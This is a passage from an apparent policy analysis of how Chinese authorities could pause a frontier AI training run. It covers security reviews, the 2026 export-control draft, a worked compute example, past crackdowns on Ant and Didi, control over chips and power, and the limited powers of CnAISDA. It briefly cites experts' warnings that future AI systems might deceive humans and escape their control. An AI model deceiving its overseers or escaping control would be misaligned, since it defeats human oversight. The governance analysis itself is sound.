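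The Cybersecurity Review Office, part of the CAC, runs cybersecurity reviews with a dozen other agencies, including the NDRC, MIIT and the ministries of public and state security. If one of them thinks a platform company's data processing may threaten national security, the office can open a review once the Party's cyberspace commission approves. A full review can last more than six months, which is longer than many training runs. But during the review, the company has to take the steps reviewers require to reduce the risk, which could include suspending training.

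These reviews are probably the most practical legal basis for a halt. Officials need to show only a possible effect on national security, the agencies that influence data centres already take part, and the company can't appeal the result. The main weakness is that the agencies designed the reviews to deal with stolen data, foreign control and vulnerable infrastructure. The list of risks they cover doesn't include a model's capabilities, so reviewers would have to rely on the catch-all item at the end. They would also have to know about the training run, which no company has to report.

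### Agents and research ethics

In May 2026, Chinese authorities issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao groups the guidelines with new rules on ethics and human-like AI as part of a shift from broad principles to more detailed, operational rules. Agents matter to a pause because developers can use them internally to build the next model. But the guidelines can't create penalties, because China's Administrative Penalty Law allows only laws, regulations and formal agency rules to do so. An official who found a dangerous agent would have to rely on the Cybersecurity Law or a security review instead.

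The ethics rules apply more directly to research. On 3 April 2026, MIIT and nine other agencies issued trial measures on the ethical review of AI science and technology. According to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, they follow 2023 rules that make each institution primarily responsible for reviewing its own work. Those 2023 rules let an institution's ethics committee suspend or end a project it has approved. A committee at Alibaba or DeepSeek could therefore, in principle, stop a training run, which the CAC can't do through the filing system. But the company appoints the committee, and its members would be ruling on a project their employer's future might depend on.

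### The export controls of October 2026

In early July 2026, Reuters reported on a month of meetings between China's commerce ministry and leading AI companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Officials from the NDRC also attended. They discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, both closed and open, including some not yet released.

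One source told Reuters that officials also discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under national security law and restricting who could fund AI start-ups. Two sources said authorities were deeply worried about Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking capabilities, and feared that Washington might use it against China.

On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the science ministry published Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The previous revision, in July 2025, added technology for making lithium-ion batteries, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*. The new draft, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in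 AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power.

Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through the draft's annex item by item. The most relevant entries are listed below. "Restricted" means that an export needs a licence.

| Technology | What the draft covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The largest or most capable models | At least 10^26 FLOP of training, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten | Restricted |
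| Models trained on "important data" | Any size | Restricted |
| Models trained on "core data" | Any size | Banned |
| Advanced agents | Tasks of at least 20 steps, at least 60 agents at once, at least 200 tools | Restricted |
| AI-assisted discovery of software flaws | – | Restricted |
| AI-driven creation and mutation of malicious code | – | Banned |
| AI chip design | 14 nanometres or below | Restricted |
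| Computing clusters | More than 10,000 accelerator chips | Restricted |

The Data Security Law defines "core data" as data that directly bears on national security, the economy or major public interests, and "important data" is the level below it.

A model needs to meet only one of the three tests in the first row. The first, 10^26 FLOP, is also the figure in California's 2025 law on frontier developers. The second would cover a successor the same size as Moonshot's Kimi K3, before anyone measured its abilities. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, making it the largest open model in the world at its launch, according to the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily in *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026).

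The third test depends on a model's rank in mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. A model can therefore drop off the list as rivals release better ones. Kimi K3 fell from third to ninth on one index within about two months. A smaller model with the same record would still have needed a licence, but not if it had fallen two more places. Nobody can apply this test during training either, because an unfinished model has no public ranking.

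### What the export controls leave alone

A ministry spokesperson explained the exemptions the same day in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Restricted technology counts as exported if it moves from China to another country. A company does not export a restricted model by letting foreign customers use it through an API, app or website, or by offering a lightweight version on a phone or computer. Installing the full model on servers abroad is an export, but a company that uses its own overseas cloud may get an automatic licence.

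New open-source releases would also qualify for automatic licences, which the ministry describes as close to immediate. So would companies that build their own data centres abroad or do joint research using foreign resources. The controls do not cover technology that is already public through an open-source release or an academic paper.

This is very different from the limits on foreign access itself that officials considered at the summer meetings. Companies may have talked them out of those limits. Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, quotes two lawyers who took part in the consultations. They said that officials kept adjusting the AI entries over several months and that the published draft reflected many of the companies' concerns. According to the same post, the rules are meant to manage the act of exporting,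 not the technology itself.

The draft could still help halt the publication of weights, which the filing system probably doesn't cover. Once the catalogue takes effect, a company would need a licence to publish the weights of a restricted model. The ministries would grant licences automatically at first, but they could later end automatic approval and decide case by case. They would then have a formal way to keep a dangerous model's weights from spreading abroad.

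The ban on malicious-code technology might go further. GLM-5.3 can turn security fixes into working attacks, and if officials decided that such a model contained the banned technology, no licence would be available. The ministry has not made clear whether the ban covers general-purpose models or only tools built for the purpose.

### The registration duty already in force

One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue replaces the draft, a company must register with the commerce ministry before exporting any listed technology, even if the export had already begun. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control that extends to the technology. The ministry can add other cases by notice.

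The form covers who is exporting what, to whom, in which country, for what use and at what price. Companies have to work out for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

Registration gives the ministry information, but it isn't a licence. Some English coverage blurred the difference, including the ChinaTechNews.com story *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian wrote in Chinese that the two companies had completed the registration and gone ahead with open-source releases and overseas licensing. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange much the same on 23 October about some of its models. Neither statement is evidence that officials examined the models for danger.

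The ministries accepted comments until 15 November. By early December they did not appear to have published a final catalogue, so the registration duty still applied and the licensing system had not begun.

### A 145-day training run

The export draft defines a frontier model partly by its training, which might seem to give the state a say over the training itself. A worked example shows why it doesn't. A company starts a run on 1 January 2027 with 20,000 chips. Each can perform up to 10^15 operations per second, about as many as an Nvidia H100, and the company achieves 40 percent of that in practice. The whole cluster therefore performs:

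20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 operations per second

At that rate the run needs 12.5 million seconds to reach 10^26 operations, or about 145 days. It crosses the threshold on 25 May.

| Point in the model's life | Does the company have to ask or tell any authority? |
|---|---|
| Days 1 to 144 | No |
| Day 145, when training passes 10^26 FLOP | No |
| Internal use | No |
| API for customers abroad | No |
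| Chatbot for the mainland public | Yes, through a filing with the CAC |
| Licensing the model to a foreign company | Yes, by registering now, and with a licence once the catalogue takes effect |
| Publishing the weights | Yes, by registering now, and with an automatic licence once the catalogue takes effect |

No authority is guaranteed a say on any of the 145 days. Officials could use a security review or an emergency order to intervene on any of them if they knew about the run and were willing to stretch the law. The cluster has twice as many chips as the draft's threshold for cluster technology, but this doesn't matter as long as the company keeps that technology in China.

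Even a rule that stopped training at 10^26 FLOP could come too late. The model might become dangerous on day 60, after about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the company's engineers might discover this when they tested a saved copy. Larger clusters would leave officials less time, since 100,000 of the same chips would reach the threshold in 29 days. Requiring notice before a run begins would be more useful. A company knows roughly how much computing it has planned, so it could tell officials in December that the run would reach the threshold in May.

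### What an AI law could add

A comprehensive AI law could create such a duty. The NPC included AI legislation in its work plans for both 2025 and 2026, but it has not published an official draft, according to Legal 500. Xi's July call for new AI laws may speed up the process. But the NPC's Standing Committee normally reads a bill three times before passing it, so the run in the example would almost certainly finish under the present rules.

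Chinese legal scholars have written their own draft AI laws. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led work on a *Model Artificial Intelligence Law*, with Zhou Hui as lead drafter. This draft would require a permit to develop or offer AI on a "negative list". Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law led a rival draft, which would create extra duties for "critical AI", including foundation models above a certain scale.

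Zhou and Zhang later wrote an article in *Science* with other experts, including Alibaba's Fu Hongyu and DeepSeek's Wu Shaoqing. According to *AI Safety in China #23*, the group argued that China encourages innovation by regulating services and exempting research and the open-sourcing of models. It still recommended more caution with frontier models, because misuse of open models could create extreme risks.

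A roundtable of Chinese legal experts went further in May 2026, proposing a simple filing for basic open-source tools and security reviews for more advanced ones, according to a summary in a Supreme People's Court journal that Reuters described in its July report. Developers would have to keep the most sensitive frontier models off the public market or restrict them to use inside China. These rules would govern release, so a company could still train such a model and use it internally.

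The negative list is the only one of these proposals that would clearly require permission before training. If it included models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the company in the example would have to apply for a permit before 1 January, and officials could stop the run by refusing it. The scholars left the government to decide what the list would include.

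## How Beijing has stopped companies before

Gaps in the law may matter less than they seem, because Chinese officials often stop companies without a clear legal basis. Since 2020 they have blocked the world's largest share offering two days before it was due, removed the leading ride-hailing app from app stores and closed most of the tutoring industry. In early 2023 the German think tank MERICS judged that the party-state seemed to have brought its big technology companies under control.

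These cases show that Beijing can act against large companies within days. But it mostly stopped sales, sign-ups and purchases, and never ordered engineers to stop developing a technology. To halt a training run, officials would probably have to combine a direct instruction with control over chips, data centres or electricity.

### Administrative guidance

Chinese officials often use administrative guidance, meaning instructions that they give companies in meetings or notices without a published legal order. A common form is the administrative interview, in which officials summon a company to a meeting. Chun-Kit Ng writes in the online journal ProMarket that an interview has no direct legal effect but often comes before stronger action. Companies have good reason to listen, since the same officials may be able to investigate them or hold up a licence. The courts are unlikely to help much,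 since Chinese agencies rarely face judicial oversight, according to Angela Huyue Zhang's *Agility Over Stability* (2022).

Officials can also send companies unpublished instructions, or stop approving a product without saying why. Having app stores remove an app is usually a more formal step, and it doesn't require the developer's cooperation.

AI developers already receive such summonses. In February 2026 the market regulator called in seven platform companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, about their promotions. In its *China regulatory update*, the law firm CMS says the meeting may have concerned the "red envelope" giveaways that companies used to promote AI before the Chinese New Year.

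Guidance can fail if a company doubts that harsher action will follow. In August and September 2025, regulators in Guizhou province and the city of Zhengzhou separately interviewed Ctrip, China's dominant online travel company, about unfair treatment of hotels and other merchants. Ng found that Ctrip made no substantive progress on the problems. The national regulator opened an investigation in January 2026 and in July imposed a penalty of 5.18 billion yuan (about $720 million) for the same practices. A frontier developer might likewise ignore a provincial office but would be much less likely to ignore a central agency.

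### Five cases

The table compares five halts. Outsiders rarely know when leaders made a decision, so the times run from the first known official action.

| | Ant Group, 2020 | Didi, 2021 | Video games, 2021–22 | Tutoring, 2021 | Nvidia chips, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who ordered it | Shanghai exchange, after financial regulators summoned Ant's leaders | Cybersecurity Review Office and CAC | National Press and Publication Administration | Party leadership and State Council | CAC |
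| Legal basis given | Listing rules | National security and cybersecurity laws | None | A policy document | None published |
| Time to effect | 1 day | Same day for sign-ups, 2 days for the app | Immediate | About 5 months to convert existing companies | Within days |
| What stopped | Share offering | New users and downloads | New game licences | For-profit tutoring in school subjects | Orders and testing |
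| What carried on | Payments, lending, insurance | Rides for existing users | Licensed games, development, sales abroad | Non-profit classes, art and sport, underground lessons | Use of chips already installed |
| How it ended | Overhaul and a fine in 2023 | Fine in 2022, sign-ups resumed in 2023 | Licences resumed after 263 days | No announced end | Wider limits in 2026, then partial easing |

Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma, was due to list its shares on 5 November 2020. On 2 November the central bank and three other financial regulators summoned Ma and two executives, according to Pandaily's *Shanghai and Hong Kong Halt Ant Group’s IPO* (2020). The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day, and Hong Kong halted its part of the offering.

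The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) cites two listing rules and lists the regulators' interview among its reasons. The interview had no direct legal force, but it helped create the grounds for a formal suspension. Ant called off the offering two days later, and the exchange's *Q&A on the Suspension of IPO by Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2021) describes this as the company's own choice.

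Ant kept operating while it carried out the overhaul Beijing demanded. In July 2023 regulators fined it 7.123 billion yuan ($984 million) and said they were moving to "normalised supervision", Hong Kong Free Press (2023) reported. Ant's planned share buyback valued the company at $78.5 billion, almost 70 percent less than in 2020, according to Fortune (2023).

The Didi case shows how quickly a security review can take effect. Regulators had reportedly suggested that the ride-hailing company delay its New York listing, but it went ahead. Two days later, on 2 July 2021, the Cybersecurity Review Office opened a review under the National Security Law and the Cybersecurity Law. The office told Didi to stop registering new users during the review, according to the notice in DigiChina's *Translation* (2021). On 4 July the CAC ordered app stores to remove the app for illegally collecting personal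 information, as the law blog Inside Privacy reported.

DiDi (2021) said that its operations otherwise continued as normal. The CAC fined the company 8.026 billion yuan in July 2022 and its two top executives 1 million yuan each, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2022). Didi could not register new users again until January 2023. After months without new sign-ups, it still held 70 percent of the market between March and August 2022, down from 90 percent before the crackdown, according to Caixin's *Didi Gets Green Light to Sign Up New Users* (2023).

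The freeze on video game licences is the closest parallel to a halt in AI filings. A game needs a licence from the National Press and Publication Administration before it can go on sale in mainland China. The agency approved a batch of games on 22 July 2021 and no more until 11 April 2022. It never announced a freeze or gave a legal reason. Studios could still develop new games, sell those that already had a licence and release others abroad. If the CAC stopped issuing filing numbers, AI developers could do much the same.

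The tutoring ban went much further. On 24 July 2021 the Party and the State Council published a policy barring companies from tutoring schoolchildren in academic subjects for profit. Existing companies had until the end of the year to become non-profits. In early 2022 the Ministry of Education reported that the number of in-person tutoring businesses had fallen from about 124,000 to under 10,000.

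Beijing closed the large tutoring companies quickly, but demand for tutoring didn't disappear, and it was still pursuing individual tutors over two years after the ban. By September 2021 the ministry was already telling local officials to look for tutors who posed as housekeepers or live-in teachers, and for parents who pooled money to hire a tutor. In October 2023 new rules took effect with fines of up to 100,000 yuan for illegal tutoring.

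### The chip instructions

The limits on Nvidia chips are the most useful precedent for a training pause because developers need chips to train models. In August 2025 Beijing began discouraging purchases of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. In mid-September the CAC told Alibaba and other companies to stop testing another chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and cancel their orders. Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reported that several had planned to buy tens of thousands. Engadget's *China reportedly bans tech companies from buying NVIDIA's AI chips* reported that they then told their suppliers to stop work on the chip.

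Officials later extended the limits. Global Trade Alert (2025), which tracks trade restrictions, lists a reported ban in November 2025 on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres. In January 2026 officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy Nvidia's more powerful H200 unless necessary, and customs officers told import agents it was not permitted. One person briefed on the matter called the wording "basically a ban for now", according to The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. Officials gave no reasons and didn't say how long the limits would last.

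The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) described the instruction to buy only when "necessary" as deliberately vague. Such vagueness lets officials change course without repealing a rule, but it would make a pause harder to interpret, because neither the companies nor a foreign government could point to a text that defined the pause.

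Beijing eased the limits in July. According to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), companies could ask to buy H200 chips if they said how many they wanted and why, but total approvals might stay below 200,000. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that by November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

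Some buyers got around the limits. Three people told Reuters (via AsiaOne) that small quantities of chips had reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. The price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan. American export rules also restricted supply, so Beijing's controls alone don't explain the price, but it suggests that smuggling fell far short of demand.

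### Stopping a training run

A training run is harder to stop than a consumer app because no customer sees it. Officials can check whether an app is still in the stores, but they can't tell from outside whether a data centre is training a new model or running an old one. But China has only a few frontier developers, compared with the more than 100,000 tutoring businesses it had, so officials could summon the heads of all six leading AI companies to one meeting and tell them to stop.

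If a company refused or cheated, the state could withhold things it needs for training.

| Input | Who could withhold it | How | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported chips | Customs, NDRC, MIIT, CAC | Refuse imports or tell companies not to buy | Installed chips keep working |
| Chinese chips | Ministries and state-backed manufacturers | Redirect or suspend deliveries | Companies already have stocks |
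| Data centres | MIIT, NDRC, state telecom companies | Suspend a licence or withdraw rented capacity | Large developers own some of their own |
| Electricity | Grid companies and local governments | Disconnect a site | May also cut off other users |
| Rented capacity abroad | The foreign operator or its government | End the contract or restrict access | Beijing can act only through the Chinese customer |

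Withholding chips works too slowly to stop a run already under way. The 10,000 H200s that some companies received would be enough to train a frontier model. An H200 is about as fast as the chips in the earlier example of a 145-day run, so 10,000 of them, half as many chips as in that example, would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days. A halt to imports would therefore mainly limit the size and speed of later runs. It would have less effect on a company that trains on Chinese chips, as Meituan does.

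Control over Chinese chips could fill part of that gap. Huawei designs the best-known ones, and SMIC, a partly state-owned manufacturer, makes many of them. Officials could ask both companies to delay deliveries to frontier developers. But Beijing has spent years trying to build up the chip industry, and a long halt would deprive the industry of important customers.

Data centres offer a faster way to stop a training run. State telecom companies own many of them and could withdraw the capacity they rent to developers. Private operators need a licence to rent out space or computing, which gives MIIT some influence over them too. But Alibaba and other large companies run their own sites. Because a site may also serve banks, shops or hospitals, officials would probably tell the operator to shut down only the training cluster.

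Cutting off a data center's electricity would be the bluntest way to stop training. The cluster of 20,000 chips in the earlier example would need about 28 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling. The state owns the companies that run China's main power grids, so officials could disconnect a site of that size even if its owner objected. Backup generators might keep it running for hours or days. The company would still have the latest saved copy of the model and could continue training elsewhere unless officials stopped that too.

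Chinese authorities have cut off electricity to stop computing before. In June 2021, during a national crackdown on cryptocurrency mining, Sichuan province gave power companies two days to disconnect 26 suspected mines. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance recorded no bitcoin mining in China in July and August, but by September the country's share had returned to about 22 percent of the world total. The centre thought many miners had continued in secret and hidden their locations.

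A frontier developer would find this harder. Mining machines can work separately in small sheds, while the chips in a training run normally need very fast connections and a large shared power supply. Developers can split a run between sites, though this makes the work slower and more complicated.

### Computing power abroad

Chinese companies also rent computing power in other countries, where Beijing can't cut off the electricity. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that overseas data centres could supply about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

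Beijing's own import policy has kept some of this capacity abroad. ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s under import licences in August, but most of each company's allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). The policy limits the number of American chips in China but puts some of the most useful ones beyond the reach of Chinese officials.

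Beijing would have to act through the companies to stop training runs overseas. It could order a parent company in China to stop the runs, and punish its executives if the company refused. Officials could also use China's foreign exchange controls to delay payments abroad, or block the transfer of data that a run needs. A subsidiary that already had the money and data might be able to finish its run anyway, especially if the parent company didn't try very hard to stop it.

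The United States has more direct control over this capacity because most of it depends on American chips. In mid-November 2026 the Trump administration restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in third countries. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors this would probably affect the training schedules for its next models.

Suppliers soon went further. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) describes sellers who refused to supply cloud companies if any of the capacity would go to Chinese customers. Nvidia also told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to *Less than a week after Jensen Huang joining back as CEO* (2026). If these limits last, Chinese developers will have to do more of their training in China. They would then have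 less computing power overall, but Beijing would control more of it.

### Local governments and state investors

Local governments could fail to fully enforce even a clear order from Beijing. They want AI companies for their jobs, tax revenue and prestige. Some subsidise these companies, and some own shares in them. In March 2025, state-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu agreed to invest about 1.8 billion yuan in Z.ai, then called Zhipu. A long halt could reduce the value of those stakes.

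Zhang found a similar problem in the years before the 2020 crackdown. After the State Council launched its "Internet Plus" plan in 2015, local governments set up incubators and pilot schemes for internet companies. Regulators avoided strict enforcement that might slow growth, even as complaints increased. Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, had first proposed Internet Plus, according to an interview in The Wire China that also describes how technology companies lobbied for official support. Chen and Xu studied content regulation and the protection of minors, and found that companies and social groups help shape the rules. They also reject the picture of a single state-driven system.

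The central government can soften its own orders too. Officials began to relax the H200 limits about six months after telling companies not to buy the chips. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said Beijing wanted to ease a training bottleneck temporarily while still pursuing self-sufficiency. A pause could be loosened in the same way, because companies' need for computing power helped loosen a restriction that the government itself had chosen. But Beijing was still holding back most of the chips in November.

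Zhang argues that once the top leaders intervene, agencies at every level compete to show that they are carrying out the leadership's wishes, which can lead them to enforce the rules too aggressively. Tutoring companies provided jobs and tax revenue, but local officials still closed most of them within months. Local interests would therefore probably weaken quiet guidance from a ministry more than they would weaken a campaign led by Xi.

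Central officials could deal directly with the six developers, but they would need local help to inspect data centres across the country. A local government that owned part of a developer, or had paid for its data centre, might accept a claim that the chips were only running an existing chatbot. The longer the pause lasted, the more the local government would stand to gain from not checking.

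## What the China AI Safety and Development Association can and cannot do

In the earlier cases, officials already wanted to stop the company. A pause over a dangerous model would more likely begin with a warning from experts, and many of China's best-connected AI safety experts belong to CnAISDA. CnAISDA could pass such a warning to senior officials and foreign institutes. But it has no known staff or budget of its own, doesn't test models, and can't order a company to stop.

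### How China got an AI safety institute

In November 2023, Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in England, which a Chinese delegation attended. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how a small group of Chinese experts then worked to create a counterpart. Several of them publicly welcomed the idea at a conference in June 2024. A month later, the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that set economic and social goals for the next five years, called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system".

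Many observers expected an institute that would test Chinese models. Over the following months, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent the Chinese institute. An international network of AI safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not among its ten founding members, although some Chinese experts joined parts of the meeting. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) suggests that China was left out at least partly because it had no institute to represent it.

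CnAISDA debuted on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Xue Lan, who chaired the event, presented CnAISDA as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute and said it would represent the Chinese side in dealings with other such institutes. This account comes from *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), by the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), which Xue heads at Tsinghua University.

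The founders built CnAISDA mainly to talk to foreigners. Singer and colleagues found few signs that it would take on work inside China, and they think the government backed it largely to get a place in the international discussion.

### A network with an address at Tsinghua

CnAISDA has eight founding members. Six are Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. The other two are research bodies under the industry ministry (MIIT). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank that also evaluates models. The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) provides services to the government and industry bodies.

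CCID is an unusual member because it has little connection to AI safety. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the national semiconductor industry association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to provide administrative support, or to represent industry and balance the members who worry most about safety. If it is there for balance, CnAISDA might struggle to agree to call for a pause.

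Tsinghua is the centre of the network. CnAISDA's address and telephone number are there, and so are its best-known figures. Andrew Yao runs Tsinghua's College of AI, and Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, leads the university's Center for International Security and Strategy. Fu became CnAISDA's main public spokesperson, although its website did not list her.

The government brought the rival institutions together instead of choosing a winner, but this left nobody clearly in charge. In February 2025, DigiChina found that the association's website listed ten experts but no director. Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit* described the association as a loose network without a secretariat or executive body, "not even a concrete organization". If members disagreed about whether a model was dangerous, it isn't clear who could settle the dispute or sign a warning for the whole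 network.

CnAISDA's relationship with the government is also vague. Fu wrote that it had government support, and Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the NDRC, China's planning agency, said the same in July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* calls Huo's statement the first public confirmation from an official. The statement doesn't establish that the NDRC supervises CnAISDA, or that anyone in government has to read its work. A foreign government would have trouble telling whether a message from CnAISDA came from the Chinese government or only from a group of professors.

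The association's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order and calls the body a research network. Singer and colleagues think the English name may be meant to emphasize safety to foreigners, while development remains the priority at home.

### Compared with the British and American institutes

Singer and colleagues found no separate staff, research team or budget at CnAISDA in June 2025, whereas Britain set up its AISI with about £50 million a year ($68 million) and more than 100 full-time staff. Their October article in AI Frontiers, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, reported that CnAISDA still had none of these and called it more of an engagement platform than a supervision system. In July 2026, CnAISDA still described itself as a collaborative network.

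| | CnAISDA | Britain's AISI | CAISI (United States) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Network of eight institutions | Government body | Government body |
| Tests models itself | No | Yes | Yes |
| Access before release | No known right | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers |
| Power to block a release | None | None | None |

The three bodies differ more in their ability to evaluate models than in their power to block them. Neither the British nor the American institute could have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3, and neither can stop an American company from releasing a model. But within a week of Kimi K3's launch, they measured its hacking ability and published the results. CnAISDA would have had to ask one of its members to do this.

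Several of those members do test models, and they can examine any Chinese model once it is on sale or its weights are public. Earlier access is harder to get. The Shanghai AI Laboratory may be the most capable tester in the country, but Asia Society found little public evidence that the lab can demand unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affect regulators' approvals. The lab also builds its own frontier models, so a rival might reasonably hesitate to share an unfinished one.

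### What it could do in a pause today

Suppose researchers at a CnAISDA member conclude on a Monday that a new Chinese model can break into corporate networks without help. The model is already available as a service, and the company plans to publish the weights on Friday. The researchers can warn the company. CAICT can tell MIIT, and Xue Lan can contact the State Council, which he advises. Fu Ying or Yao can call colleagues in London.

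None of those people has to answer, and the company can publish on Friday. If the model were still inside the company, the researchers would probably not know about it.

CnAISDA could therefore help with only some of the steps in a pause. It could help detect a danger through its members, advise the officials who decide, and carry informal messages abroad. It could not issue or enforce an order, and it has no inspectors to check that work had stopped. It also could not promise a foreign government that China would stop.

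A document that the association's founders presented in Paris, which Singer and colleagues reprint in English and Chinese, says that the world should be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". This wording would cover publishing weights and running a finished model, but it doesn't mention training.

The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that could cause a catastrophe or threaten human existence, while the Chinese version calls for early warnings without mentioning thresholds. Only an agreed threshold could start a pause without further debate, so the Chinese wording is closer to what CnAISDA can do now.

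### Whether officials listen

A warning from these people would carry weight even without legal force. Xi Jinping wrote Yao a public letter of praise in 2024. In July 2025, Yao and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo. Xue previously chaired a science ministry advisory body that in 2021 published ethical norms calling for AI to remain under human control.

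They also have a long record of taking extreme risks seriously. At a Shanghai conference in 2024, Yao said that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". Yao, Xue and Fu all signed the Shanghai Consensus of July 2025, in which Chinese and Western experts warned that future systems might deceive humans and escape their control. Chinese officials might suspect that an American call for a pause was an attempt to hold China back, but they would find it harder to say that about a warning from Yao.

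The group might still disagree about what should stop. In a February 2025 article about the launch, Fu defended open-source AI against the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had warned that publishing powerful models could lead to catastrophe. She accepted that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency makes problems easier to find. Fu, CnAISDA's most prominent spokesperson, might therefore be reluctant to support a halt to publishing weights.

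The strongest evidence of CnAISDA's influence on policy comes from the standards committee, TC260. Two of CnAISDA's listed experts, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Wei Kai of CAICT, are chair and vice-chair of TC260's AI safety working group. At the group's first meeting in March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to *AI Safety in China #26*. Days later, TC260 listed agent safety and assessments of the maturity of AI safety management among its priorities for the year. Zhou and Wei now help write the standards that companies follow, but they hold those posts through their jobs at their own institutions and might have got them without CnAISDA.

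The leadership's language has also moved closer to theirs. In April 2025, two months after the Paris launch, a Politburo study session called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. In July 2026, Xi used the phrase "loss of control" in a speech at the World AI Conference. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, writing in DigiChina's forum on the speech, calls this his first known mention of that risk in connection with AI specifically.

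This shift may have other explanations. The expert who briefed the Politburo in April 2025 was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not one of CnAISDA's founding members. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group argues in the same forum that the leadership treated model safety as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged, and became more interested as those models approached the frontier. If she is right, Xi might have said much the same without CnAISDA. Arcesati also doubts that his words show concern about AI systems pursuing goals their makers didn't intend.

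Companies' obligations have changed much less. The standard for model filings, which took effect nine months after CnAISDA's launch, lists 31 risks, none of which covers hacking ability or loss of control. An Asia Society contributor who visited Shanghai in July 2026 found that loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention.

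Companies' clearest promises are voluntary. In December 2024, before CnAISDA existed, an industry alliance guided by MIIT published safety commitments from 17 companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent. CnAISDA presented an updated version in July 2025. The new text added a promise to take part in international discussions and mentioned risks in "frontier fields" without defining them. It also dropped earlier references to agents and robots.

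Concordia AI counted five new signatories: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecom equipment maker ZTE. None of them is a leading frontier developer. AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was missing from the second round, but Concordia AI described the five as joining the original 17. As Concordia AI summarises them, none of the commitments requires a company to stop training or hold back a model.

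CnAISDA's members have probably influenced leaders' discussions more than the rules developers must follow. That influence could still matter in an emergency, since halting frontier development would need those leaders' approval.

### From a plenary to a closed meeting

CnAISDA's first big event in China was a three-hour plenary at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. It was the conference's first main session on safety. Hinton, Bengio and Yao spoke. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, which advises MIIT and helps write national standards, warned that people could misuse AI to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

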